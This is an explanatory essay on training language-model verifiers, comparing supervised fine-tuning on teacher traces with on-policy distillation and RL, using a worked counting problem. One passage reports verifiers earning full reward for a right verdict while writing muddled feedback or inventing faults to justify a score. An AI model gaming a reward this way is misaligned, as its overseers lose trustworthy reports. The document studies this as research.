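# Why fine-tuning on a teacher's reasoning traces may not teach a model to judge its own errors

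## Verifiers, teacher traces and the claim in dispute

A verifier is a language model that reads a problem and an attempted solution, then accepts or rejects the solution, usually after writing out some reasoning. The model that wrote the solution is called the generator. A verifier that also writes feedback to help the generator fix its solution is called a critic, and the generator's revision in response is called refinement. The generator and verifier can be separate models or the same model given different prompts.

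Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used verification to train a theorem-proving model, choose among its proofs and guide their repair. During training, the verifier's score for each proof was the generator's reward. The finished model could both write proofs and judge them. On hard competition problems, it started with 64 candidate proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. It kept the 64 proofs with the best average scores, paired each with eight of the analyses of that proof, preferring those that reported a fault, and wrote a new version of the proof from every pair. It repeated this process until a proof passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. The system solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

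Verifiers also help people oversee models whose work they cannot fully check. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained critics to point out problems in model-written code, because training on human ratings is limited by how well the raters can evaluate the output (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). By October 2025, a later automated code reviewer at OpenAI was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, 2025). Mathematics has the same difficulty. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 preprints by an internal model and withdrew three of them for errors in less than a day, probably before anyone could have read all the others (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

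In many of these uses, a model checks its own output or that of a close relative, and errors seem harder to catch in that case. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge their own and each other's wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than the others', even after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how hard each generator's errors were to catch. OpenAI's code reviewer shares an underlying model with the code generator, and Trębacz and colleagues found that it caught a smaller share of known bugs in that generator's code than in code written by people, though bugs in model-written code may simply be harder to find. Shao and colleagues saw something similar in proofs. When a generator had to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found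 the flaw.

### Three ways to train a verifier

The student is the model being trained, whose own attempts need judging. A common way to turn it into a verifier is to train it to reproduce examples of good judging written by a better-informed model, the teacher. The teacher may be a stronger model, or it may be the same model with the correct solution pasted into its prompt, called a reference-conditioned teacher. The step-by-step text the teacher writes before its verdict is called a reasoning trace.

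Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the student to predict a fixed set of such texts token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the loss, the quantity that training drives down, as the average over all the examples of

$$\ell(x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the text to reproduce, $T$ is its length in tokens, and $y_t$ is its $t$-th token. The tokens before $y_t$, written $y_{<t}$, are the prefix. The student, with parameters $\theta$, gives the next token the probability $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. The loss on that token is the negative logarithm of this probability, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 1/2 and 4.6 for a probability of 1/100. For a verifier, $x$ contains the problem and the attempt, and $y$ contains the critique and the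 verdict.

In this formula, only the tokens of $y$ count toward the loss, a practice that Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as prompt masking. A student can therefore see many wrong solutions in its prompts without the loss ever training it to write one. The prefix $y_{<t}$ always comes from the fixed text during training, but once the student works alone, it continues from its own output. Text that the current student produced is called on-policy, and text from any other source is off-policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that picks the next action, which here is the next token. *A Brief Overview* (2026) calls SFT inherently off-policy because its prefixes come from fixed text. The concern is that small departures from the teacher's text compound when the student works alone.

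Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the student on its own sampled attempts instead of a target text, so all the training text is on-policy. Each attempt receives a score, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more probable. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a form of RL in which a simple rule computes the reward by comparing the output with a reference. This reward is a single number for the whole trace, so it provides less information than SFT, which supplies a target at every token.

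Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher, either offline or on-policy. In offline distillation, the student learns from text the teacher has generated. Ideally, the student would match the teacher's probabilities over every text the teacher could generate, but this requires a sum over all those texts that nobody can compute. In practice, one likely text stands in for all of them, and Lambert shows that the formula then reduces to the SFT loss above. Some versions also keep the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which gives the student a richer target, but the prefixes still don't come from the student. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. This keeps the token-by-token guidance of SFT but applies it to prefixes the student actually produces.

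The claim in dispute is that SFT on a teacher's traces does not teach a model to catch its own errors. Wu and Raghunathan (2026) report in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* that a verifier fine-tuned on teacher-written feedback brought no gain. They attributed the failure, on the models and data they tried, to SFT being off-policy.

### A counting problem and a wrong answer

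An example from their paper's appendix helps show what could have gone wrong. The problem is to count how many of the 125 triples $(a, b, c)$ of whole numbers from 1 to 5 give a product $(a+b)(a+c)(b+c)$ that is not divisible by 4.

If the three numbers are all odd or all even, all three sums are even and their product is divisible by 8, so none of these triples counts. Otherwise, two of the numbers share a parity and the third differs, so exactly one of the sums is even. Whether the triple counts then depends on whether that sum is a multiple of 4.

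For triples with two odd numbers and one even, there are nine ordered pairs of odd numbers from 1, 3 and 5. Four of them (1 and 3, 3 and 5, each in either order) add up to 4 or 8, which leaves five. The even number can be 2 or 4 and can be in any of three positions, so there are $5 \times 2 \times 3 = 30$ triples.

The next case has two even numbers and one odd. Of the four ordered pairs of 2 and 4, (2, 2) and (4, 4) add up to multiples of 4, so two pairs remain. The odd number has three possible values and three possible positions, so this case gives $2 \times 3 \times 3 = 18$. The answer is $30 + 18 = 48$.

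In one attempt the student, an open model called Qwen3-8B, answered 54. Wu and Raghunathan do not print its working, but there are $3 \times 2 \times 3 \times 3 = 54$ triples with two odd numbers and one even, and the student may have made the easy mistake of counting them all. If so, it treated a single even sum as never making the product divisible by 4, when it sometimes does. It wrongly included 24 triples, such as (1, 3, 2), whose product is 60. It also left out the 18 valid triples with two even numbers, such as (2, 4, 1), whose product is 90. The two mistakes partly cancel, so 54 looks plausible.

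The same Qwen3-8B, with no training as a verifier, then judged this attempt. Its verdict was to reject, which is right. Its feedback is another matter. It begins by objecting that the student considered only the case in which all three sums are odd. That case cannot arise, because the three sums add up to $2(a+b+c)$, an even number. Next comes the statement that "the number of favorable cases is not 54". The verifier then works out the number that it thinks correct, gets $3 \times 2 \times 3 \times 3 = 54$, observes that this agrees with the student, and ends: "Therefore, the final answer is actually correct." A tally of verdicts would record a success here. A generator trying to repair its solution would get no hint of the 24 triples or the 18. (On a different attempt at the same problem, which gave 14, the untrained verifier simply accepted.)

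### What can be mismatched

Suppose a developer wants the student to judge its 54 properly and gets training text from a teacher. The phrase "training on the teacher's traces" leaves three things unspecified, and much of the literature conflates them under names like "distribution mismatch".

Training text can teach a model to solve problems or to check solutions. These tasks overlap, since one way to check an answer of 54 is to solve the problem again and compare. But a student that gets 48 has learned only that something is wrong with 54, while a critic has to identify the error. Chen and colleagues train the two tasks separately. For solving, they give the model a problem and use the rule to check its answer; for checking, they give it a problem with a candidate solution and use the rule to check its judgement of that candidate.

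A strong teacher may never answer 54, and any mistakes it makes on this problem are likely to be of a different kind. A student trained on critiques of those mistakes may never have seen one like the assumption that 1 + 3 is harmless.

Finally, the developer can put the student's 54 in the prompt and still have the teacher write the entire critique. The teacher might set out a table of remainders and work straight through it. Left to itself, the student instead opens with a muddled remark about three odd sums and has to continue from there.

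"Off-policy" can apply to the solution under judgement or to the words of the critique, and a data set can be on-policy in one respect and off-policy in the other. An experiment that changes both at once cannot tell which of them mattered. Four kinds of training text cover most of the combinations in use:

| Training text | Task taught | Solution judged | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's solution | Solving | None | Teacher's |
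| Teacher's critique of a teacher's solution | Checking | Teacher's | Teacher's |
| Teacher's critique of the student's solution | Checking | Student's | Teacher's |
| Student's own critique, scored by a reward | Checking | Student's | Student's |

When a student trains on a teacher's solution, the prompt is the counting problem and the target is the derivation of 48 given above. If training succeeds, the student stops answering 54. But the training text never shows anyone examining a wrong answer and rejecting it.

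As an example of a teacher's critique of a teacher's solution, suppose a larger model handles the pairs of odd numbers correctly, forgets the pairs of even numbers and reports 30. The training target might read: "The 30 triples with two odd numbers are right, but the solution overlooks two even numbers and one odd, as in (2, 4, 1). Reject." Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained students on similar critiques in *Critique Fine-Tuning*. Their main data were 50,000 critiques by OpenAI's GPT-4o of solutions that came from educational websites by way of other language models. GPT-4o judged about 56% of the solutions correct. It had not written them, but neither had the student, which is what matters here. Training on the critiques improved the students' problem-solving. However, a model did worse when it criticised and revised its own answers than when it just answered, because it overlooked real errors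 or flagged correct work. About a fifth of a sample of 50 critiques contained inaccuracies, so training on solutions the student had not written is not the only possible cause.

When a teacher critiques the student's solution, the prompt includes that solution and its answer of 54. The training target could be: "This counts every triple with two odd numbers and one even. In 24 of them the odd numbers add up to 4 or 8, so the product is divisible by 4. It also misses 18 triples with two even numbers. Reject." A teacher given the derivation of 48 can write this by comparing the two solutions, without solving the problem. The SFT verifier that disappointed Wu and Raghunathan was trained on critiques like this, for the right task and on the generator's own errors, so they suspect the wording.

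When a reward scores the student's own critique, the developer doesn't write a target. Suppose the student samples eight critiques of the answer 54, the group size that Chen and colleagues use, and two reject it while six accept it. Because 54 is wrong, a rule gives the two rejections a reward of 1 and the acceptances 0. The training algorithm subtracts the group's mean, 0.25, and divides by its standard deviation, about 0.43. Each rejection gets +1.73 and each acceptance −0.58, so the update makes the tokens in the rejections more probable and those in the acceptances less probable. Chen and colleagues also fill each batch with half correct and half incorrect solutions, because otherwise a student could do well for a while by always giving the more common verdict.

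The feedback that rejected 54 and then called it correct would also earn the full reward, because the reward depends only on the verdict. Shao and colleagues found the same weakness with proofs, where a verifier could predict the right score while inventing the faults that supposedly justified it. They trained another model to grade the verifier's analyses and added its grade to the reward. The average quality of the analyses, as graded by that model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores did not change.

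On-policy distillation combines the last two kinds of text in the table. The student writes its critique of the 54, including its confused reasoning, and the teacher supplies a target at each token. Suppose the student has written "Therefore, the final answer is actually". A teacher with the derivation of 48 in its prompt should give "correct" a low probability as the next token, and training moves the student's prediction toward the teacher's at that point. SFT on the teacher's critiques could hardly do this, because a teacher with that derivation would seldom begin a sentence that way.

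## The view that mismatched training data is the cause

Wu and Raghunathan blamed the failure of their fine-tuned verifier on off-policy text. Their diagnosis rests on an argument from imitation learning that predates language models. In imitation learning, a learner copies an expert's recorded behaviour, and the argument is that it learns what to do only in the situations that the recordings contain.

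### How small errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained programs to play two video games, one of which involved steering a car. A learner might copy recordings of a driver who always keeps to the middle of the road. Sooner or later it will make a mistake and drift toward the edge, where it has no example to copy, so a second mistake becomes more likely.

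To put a number on this, let the task have $T$ steps, each costing at most 1 if the learner gets it wrong. In the situations that the expert reaches, let the learner disagree with the expert at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon_t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these probabilities. The learner's first mistake falls on step $t$ with probability at most $\varepsilon_t$, because until then the learner has been exactly where the expert would have been. From that point its training guarantees nothing. It may get all the remaining steps wrong, which makes $T-t+1$ counting the current one. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

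$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon.$$

With 30 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is 0.9 wrong steps per attempt. The inequality is loose, since the sum is only 0.465 if mistakes are equally likely at every step, but the growth is still quadratic. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a learner practises predicting each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, then has to work from its own predictions. The formula for that example gives 0.46 mistakes with the same 30 steps and 0.1% error rate.

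Now suppose that 0.1% is the error rate in the situations the learner gets itself into. Ross and colleagues imagine handing over the task one step at a time. At first the expert does everything. Then the learner takes the first step and the expert finishes, then the learner takes two steps, and so on until the learner does everything. Each handover costs nothing if the learner does what the expert would have done. Otherwise it costs at most $u$, the most that one wrong step can add to the total if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Adding up the $T$ handovers gives

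$$u\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; uT\varepsilon,$$

which is 0.03 when $u$ is 1. If an expert can repair a mistake within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the task is. If one wrong step ruins everything after it, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is back at 0.9. The two values of $\varepsilon$ also measure different things, and a learner may find it harder to reach 0.1% in its own situations than in the expert's.

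DAgger, the algorithm that Ross and colleagues propose, supplies the missing practice. It first trains a learner on the expert's recordings. It then lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in every situation the learner reached, adds the answers to the data and retrains on everything collected so far. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the learners comes within a constant of the linear bound.

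### What the verifier reads and what it writes

A verifier works from its prompt, which includes the solution to be checked, and the critique it has written so far. Either the solutions or the partial critiques in its training data can differ from those it encounters in use.

On the input side, errors don't compound in a single pass, because the critique doesn't alter the solution. But a verifier with a low average error rate can still have a high one on a rare kind of mistake. Suppose that 1% of the training solutions assume, as the student's answer of 54 may have done, that a single even sum never makes the product divisible by 4. If the verifier errs on 0.1% of all training solutions, all those errors could be on this mistake, so that it misses one case in ten. If 20% of the student's own solutions make the same assumption, those misses alone give an error rate of 2%, twenty times the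 training figure. If no training solution makes it, the training error rate puts no limit on how often the verifier misses it.

When a critic and a generator take turns, though, each critique shapes the next solution the critic reads, so mistakes can build up from round to round. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that act over many episodes and condition on earlier ones. The error bound grows with the square of the number of episodes when the agent trains on fixed histories, but linearly when it trains on histories it produced itself.

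The output side is closer to the driving example, because the student trains on the teacher's prefixes and then has to continue from its own. A competent teacher would hardly ever open with the impossible case of three odd sums, as Qwen3-8B did, so SFT offers almost no practice in continuing from there. Researchers call the resulting loss exposure bias. Wang, Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, define it as

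$$\mathrm{EB}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\theta}[\ell(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_q}[\ell(s)].$$

Here $s$ is a prompt with a prefix, and $\ell(s)$ measures how far the student's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's at that point. The student wrote the prefixes in the first term ($d_\theta$), and the teacher wrote those in the second ($d_q$).

The length of the critique should then matter a great deal. A verifier that answers with one token, accept or reject, has no earlier tokens of its own to condition on. With $T=1$, both bounds reduce to $\varepsilon$. At 30 steps they are 0.9 and 0.03, and at 300 steps they are 90 and 0.3. If output-side mismatch is the cause, SFT should produce a good one-token verifier but fall further behind on-policy methods as critiques get longer. If input-side mismatch is the cause, putting the student's own solutions in the prompts should help at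 any length. Experiments can separate the two by varying who wrote the flawed solutions the verifier reads and who wrote the critiques it learns from.

The figure of 0.9 counts wrong steps, which is the right measure if a generator will rely on every sentence of the feedback, but each critique has only one verdict. The chance of any error in 30 steps is at most $T\varepsilon$, or 0.03, so plain imitation can spoil at most 3% of the verdicts. Correction on the student's own text lowers this bound to $0.03u$, where $u$ is now at most 1. The theory therefore predicts more damage to a critic's feedback than to its verdicts.

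### On-policy distillation step by step

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to text. For a critic, one round goes as follows:

1. The student reads a problem and a solution, and writes a critique by sampling from its own probabilities.
2. The teacher reads that critique and, at each position, gives its probabilities for the next token after the student's words so far.
3. The training algorithm measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities at each position and adjusts the student to narrow it.
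4. The adjusted student writes new critiques, because the old ones no longer show where it goes wrong.

The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b)=\sum_v a(v)\log\frac{a(v)}{b(v)}$, where the sum runs over all possible next tokens $v$. Write $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p_\theta$ for the student's. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, set the off-policy and on-policy objectives side by side:

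$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_q}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid s))\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\theta}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s))\big].$$

The off-policy objective uses the forward KL, with the teacher first, and minimising it over the teacher's texts amounts to SFT. The on-policy objective uses the reverse KL, with the student first. *KDRL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that minimising the reverse KL is a form of reinforcement learning in which each token $y_t$ the student writes receives the reward $\log q(y_t\mid s)-\log p_\theta(y_t\mid s)$.

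Qwen3-8B's muddled critique includes the prefix "Therefore, the final answer is actually". Suppose the student assigns probability 0.6 to "correct" and 0.4 to "wrong" as the next token, while a teacher that has the right solution assigns 0.01 and 0.99. If the student generates "correct", the reward is $\log(0.01/0.6)$, about −4.1, and training makes that token less likely. At this prefix the forward KL is 0.86 and the reverse KL is 2.09, because the reverse KL heavily penalises a student for favouring a token to which the teacher assigns low probability. The source of the prefixes makes a larger difference. The teacher almost never generates this one, so its weight in the off-policy objective is close to zero, and the student could generate "correct" here every time with almost no increase in the loss. In the on-policy objective, the prefix's weight grows with how often the student generates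 it.

Prefix source and KL order are separate choices, and an experiment that changes both can mislead about which one caused the result. In *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, Di, Li and colleagues (2026) derive what a student learns from several teachers at once, and suggest counting the student's own starting policy as one of them. With two equally weighted teachers, the forward KL leads to the average of their probabilities, and the reverse KL leads to their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the right one-token verdict is "reject", and the teacher gives it a probability of 0.99 while the starting student gives it 0.5. The forward KL then yields 0.75 and the reverse KL 0.91. If the starting student is wrongly confident and gives "reject" only 0.001, the results are 0.50 and 0.24. On-policy distillation could therefore do better or worse than SFT even on one-token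 verdicts, for reasons unrelated to prefixes.

The method dates from 2023. Di and colleagues credit it to MiniLLM, by Gu and colleagues, and GKD, which Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) introduced in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. One GKD experiment used two copies of the same model. The teacher had been trained on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K and solved 20.5% of the test problems. The student, without that training, solved 14.4%. Students distilled from this teacher surpassed it, and those trained on their own text did best.

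Xu and colleagues later compared SFT with on-policy distillation on a 1.5-billion-parameter student that averaged 51.4 points across six mathematics benchmarks. SFT raised the average to 51.5, and on-policy distillation raised it to 56.1. The benchmarks test solving problems rather than judging solutions. The two methods also differ in both the prefixes and the direction of the KL divergence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

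*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) restates the argument in terms of state distributions. A state is a prompt plus a prefix of the response, and every training method has a source of states and a source of guidance. On-policy distillation gets its states from the student, as RL does, and its guidance from the teacher. Each update changes what the student writes, and therefore which states it encounters next.

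Nie tested this on a model with 0.6 billion parameters that solved 44.8% of GSM8K problems. Deliberately harsh SFT lowered its score to 42.0%, yet a student trained on its own prefixes with this damaged model as its teacher reached 46.6%. Matching the teacher one token at a time reached only 4.0%. In the version that worked, the teacher wrote a short continuation of the student's prefix, and the student trained on it with the ordinary SFT loss. But gentle SFT and on-policy distillation from the gently trained model both reached 51.2%. On the target task, then, the student's own states helped only when the teacher was bad, though this result comes from one small model and one data set.

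On-policy distillation also moves some of the mismatch to the teacher, which must now continue text it would not have written. DAgger's guarantee assumes an expert who can act well wherever the learner ends up. Wang, Yan and colleagues found that a teacher's predictions on student-written text diverged further from its predictions on its own text as the text got longer. Some divergence is natural because different texts call for different continuations. Their remedy is to let the student write until the teacher assigns too low a probability to a step, then go back to the last sound step and have the teacher continue from there. The training text keeps the student's error and joins the correction to it. This improved reasoning scores by about 3% on average. A critic's teacher may handle student-written text better than most teachers if its prompt includes the correct solution, which it can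 use to get back on track.

### When copying is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, dispute that imitation from fixed recordings has to suffer quadratic growth. The older analysis counts wrong steps one by one and takes the error rate $\varepsilon$ as given, however long the task. But the SFT loss, summed over a text, is the negative log-probability of the whole text, so minimising it estimates the expert's distribution over whole texts. They therefore ask how often the learner and the expert would differ anywhere at all. If the expert is deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same situation, the answer doesn't depend on whether one follows the learner or the expert, because both are in identical situations until they first differ. Moving from the expert's situations to the learner's, the step at which errors compounded in the older analysis,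 now costs nothing. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner loses at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

of the expert's expected reward. Here $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $n$ is the number of recordings, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the learner chooses among. The length $T$ does not appear. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no method that consults the expert in the learner's own situations can improve on this.

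They tested the claim on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and the loss did not grow significantly with task length. It did grow with length in a language task, where the model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to longer strings requiring a more complex policy.

A language-model verifier meets some of the conditions. It uses the same parameters at every step, which keeps $\log|\Pi|$ from growing with $T$, and $R$ is 1 if only the verdict counts. A teacher that samples its words is not deterministic, so the guaranteed improvement slows from $1/n$ to $1/\sqrt{n}$. But Foster and colleagues prove that practice in the learner's own situations has no general advantage in this case either.

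The condition most likely to fail is that the student can represent the teacher's policy. A reference-conditioned teacher with the derivation of 48 in its prompt can open with "the answer should be 48". The student is given only the problem and the attempt, so it could not reliably write that opening without first solving the problem. If the teacher is much larger, the student may also be too small to represent its policy.

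When the student cannot represent the teacher, error again grows with length. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, prove that next-token training can then produce a model whose error is about $T$ times that of the best student available. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports experiments on tasks of 50 to 450 steps in which the learner sees only part of the situation. These also suggest that error grows with length mainly because the student cannot represent the teacher, rather than because there are too few recordings. The results weaken the most optimistic reading of Foster and colleagues, but they don't by themselves favour on-policy training, because the limit that Rohatgi and colleagues prove applies to every objective that adds up losses token by token, including those of online imitation methods.

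On-policy training has a clearer advantage when the teacher makes random mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, assume an expert that acts well except that, with probability $\eta$ at each step, its action comes from some noise distribution. To match the expert's noise-free behavior from recordings alone, a learner needs about $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$ times as many recordings over $T$ steps as it would without noise. For $\eta$ of 1%, that factor is 1.4 at 30 steps and about 24,000 at 1,000 steps, because almost every long recording contains a mistake and then continues from it. If the learner can consult the noisy expert in situations the learner itself reaches, the amount of data it needs grows only polynomially with the number of steps.

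In their test on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, SFT learned fastest when the teacher had no noise. With 20% noise, SFT and standard on-policy distillation both learned nothing, while a variant in which the student always wrote its most probable token reached perfect accuracy. Teachers' critiques also contain errors, including about a fifth of those sampled from *Critique Fine-Tuning*. But if a teacher systematically misreads one kind of argument, practice on the student's own prefixes would only teach the student to misread it too.

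Some methods also reduce exposure bias without any text from the student. Wang, Kacuila and colleagues distinguish steps where the next token must be exact, such as a plus or minus sign in a derivation, from steps where many words would work. The SFT loss rewards only the token the teacher wrote, which suits the exact steps, while matching the teacher's full probabilities suits the flexible ones. Mixing the two losses on the teacher's text made students fit that text less closely, but the drop in exposure bias was larger than the loss of fit. The students beat on-policy baselines in reasoning and coding with about a tenth of the training compute.

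Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, trace RL's advantage over SFT to how a model handles wrong turns. They model reasoning as a search through a graph in which a fork leads to $W$ branches, each a chain of $K$ links with $L$ parallel edges per link. One branch ends at the target. SFT on shortest paths teaches the model to keep moving forward, but those paths never retreat, so training doesn't change how the model behaves when facing backward. At every other point on the way out of a wrong branch, it has $L$ ways to turn round and only one way to keep retreating. Each time it turns round, it runs to the dead end again, so the expected search time grows as $WL^K$.

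RL on the model's own attempts penalises time spent in wrong branches, so the model learns to retreat from them steadily, in time proportional to $WK$. With 15 branches, 15 links and 5 edges per link, the RL model needed about 900 steps in the simulation. The SFT formula gives roughly 460 billion steps, up to a constant factor.

Wei and Kim also prove that SFT recovers the efficient search if its training text comes from the finished RL model. That text is off-policy for the student, so the benefit came from the dead ends and retreats it contained. Their model is far simpler than a verifier, since its next move depends only on its last one and ignores the target. But the distinction between direct paths and searches with dead ends carries over to critiques. A critique that goes straight to the 24 triples wrongly counted in the answer of 54 resembles a shortest path. A critique that first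 raises three odd sums as a possible error, shows that they cannot occur and then tries another objection would give the student practice in abandoning a bad objection, even if a teacher wrote all of it.

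## The view that the obstacle is the skill or the model, not who wrote the traces

Matching the training text to the student would not help if the text taught the wrong skill, or if the student could not recognise its own errors however much it practised. There is evidence for both possibilities.

### Learning to solve without learning to check

Chen and colleagues tested whether learning to solve problems also teaches a model to check solutions. They used three open Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each for 1,000 RL steps to solve mathematics problems, and another for 1,000 steps only to judge its own solutions.

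A judging step starts with 128 problems. The current student writes eight solutions to each, and a rule labels each of the 1,024 solutions right or wrong. The pipeline throws out solutions that are malformed, too long or without a single final answer. It also drops any problem on which all eight attempts failed, because such problems are probably beyond the student. From the rest, it picks 128 solutions for the student to judge, half of them right and half wrong, spread over many problems. The student therefore gets no practice judging its solutions to problems it failed every time, where its errors may be the hardest for it to see.

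Afterwards, the original models and both trained copies judged a separate set of solutions. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, with the change from the original model in brackets.

| Student | Original model | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.58 | 45.95 (+0.37) | 62.31 (+16.73) |
| 3 billion | 59.82 | 55.19 (−4.63) | 65.69 (+5.87) |
| 7 billion | 64.46 | 68.84 (+4.38) | 69.50 (+5.04) |

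Learning to solve problems barely changed the smallest student's judgement and made the middle one's worse. But it helped the largest student, which has 7 billion parameters, nearly as much as learning to judge did. The claim that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to check its work is therefore weakest for the largest student Chen and colleagues tested.

The solutions in this test came from another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so the table does not show how well the students caught their own errors. The evidence on that comes from the smallest student, which did not get correspondingly better at judging its own solutions as it learned to solve more problems. In another test, it wrote many solutions to each problem, judged them all, and used the verdicts to adjust a majority vote over the answers. On four benchmarks, verdicts from the copy trained to judge changed the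 score by 3.4, 1.2, 1.4 and 0 points, while verdicts from the copy trained to solve changed it by 0, −1.2, 0.2 and −2.2 points. These effects are small, since 3.4 points amount to one extra problem out of 30.

Skill transferred more readily from judging to solving than from solving to judging. Across six benchmarks, the smallest student solved 21.7% of problems when trained only to judge and 20.2% when trained to solve. The figures were 29.5% and 28.5% for the middle student, and 38.4% and 38.9% for the largest. The largest student used about a quarter as many tokens when trained only to judge as when trained to solve.

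The students wrote all the text in the solving runs. If 1,000 steps of fully on-policy training can leave a model's judgement unchanged, then having the student write the text is not enough, and the task has to be right too. But the choice of task cannot explain why Wu and Raghunathan's fine-tuned verifier failed, because that verifier did train on critiques. The solving runs also leave open what SFT on a teacher's solutions would do, because their RL rewarded only the final answer, whereas a teacher's reasoning may include checks that the student can copy.

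### What distilled models learn about checking

The obvious experiment would compare one model's verdicts on the same solutions before and after supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions. Nobody appears to have published a controlled version of it, so the evidence is indirect. Much of that evidence comes from small open models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on text from its reasoning model, R1. Chen and colleagues used solutions from one of these models in their test.

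*ReJump* (2025) compared distilled models with their teachers and with the base models they started from, on mathematics problems and a number puzzle. The distilled models checked their work more often than their base models did, and almost as often as their teachers. But a model can copy the habit of checking without getting better at finding errors.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split each reasoning trace into chunks that ended in an intermediate answer and recorded the model's internal activations at the end of each chunk. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these activations whether the answer was right. For a distilled model with 8 billion parameters, the probe scored a right answer higher than a wrong one in 84% of random pairs from one mathematics data set. It did much worse on a model built from the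 same base but not trained on R1's long traces.

This suggests that SFT on a teacher's solutions can leave a student with a better internal signal of correctness. Some of that signal may only reflect how easy each problem is, which would help the probe without revealing any error. The models also used the signal poorly. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe's confidence was high enough, the models used up to 24% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy.

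A teacher that solves problems well may still be bad at judging solutions. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had people mark the errors in 1,236 long solutions and asked models to find them. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview were no better at this than ordinary chat models, and R1 scored 36% lower at finding errors in its own solutions than in those of other reasoning models.

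Later results favour reasoning models. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scored verifiers on a measure that is high only if they both accept correct steps and reject incorrect ones. The reasoning model R1 scored 62.3 out of 100, while GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, which are not reasoning models, scored 24.7 and 18.4. However, these models differ in much besides their reasoning training.

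Supervised fine-tuning can also make a verifier accept more solutions without making it better at telling valid ones from flawed ones. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) found that standard fine-tuning produced verifiers that did well on valid solutions but accepted too many flawed ones. Explanations distilled from a teacher helped some student models more than others.

### Where checking comes first

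For simple facts, learning the answer does teach a model to check it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The training text stated the facts but gave no examples of checking them. Every model still learned to verify the facts before it could produce them.

Davidson and colleagues then changed the answers and trained the models on the new statements. The models switched to producing the new answers but still accepted the old ones. Nothing in the training text indicated that the old answers were now wrong. A student trained on the derivation of 48 in the counting problem could similarly answer 48 while still accepting 54.

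Davidson and colleagues also compared large commercial models with their smaller siblings, using questions about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. The smaller models were worse at both producing and verifying facts, especially at producing them. They kept more of the ability to accept true statements than to reject false ones, so their verification leaned towards acceptance. Davidson and colleagues attribute the difference between the large and small models to distillation, but the companies do not disclose their training methods, so size alone could also be responsible.

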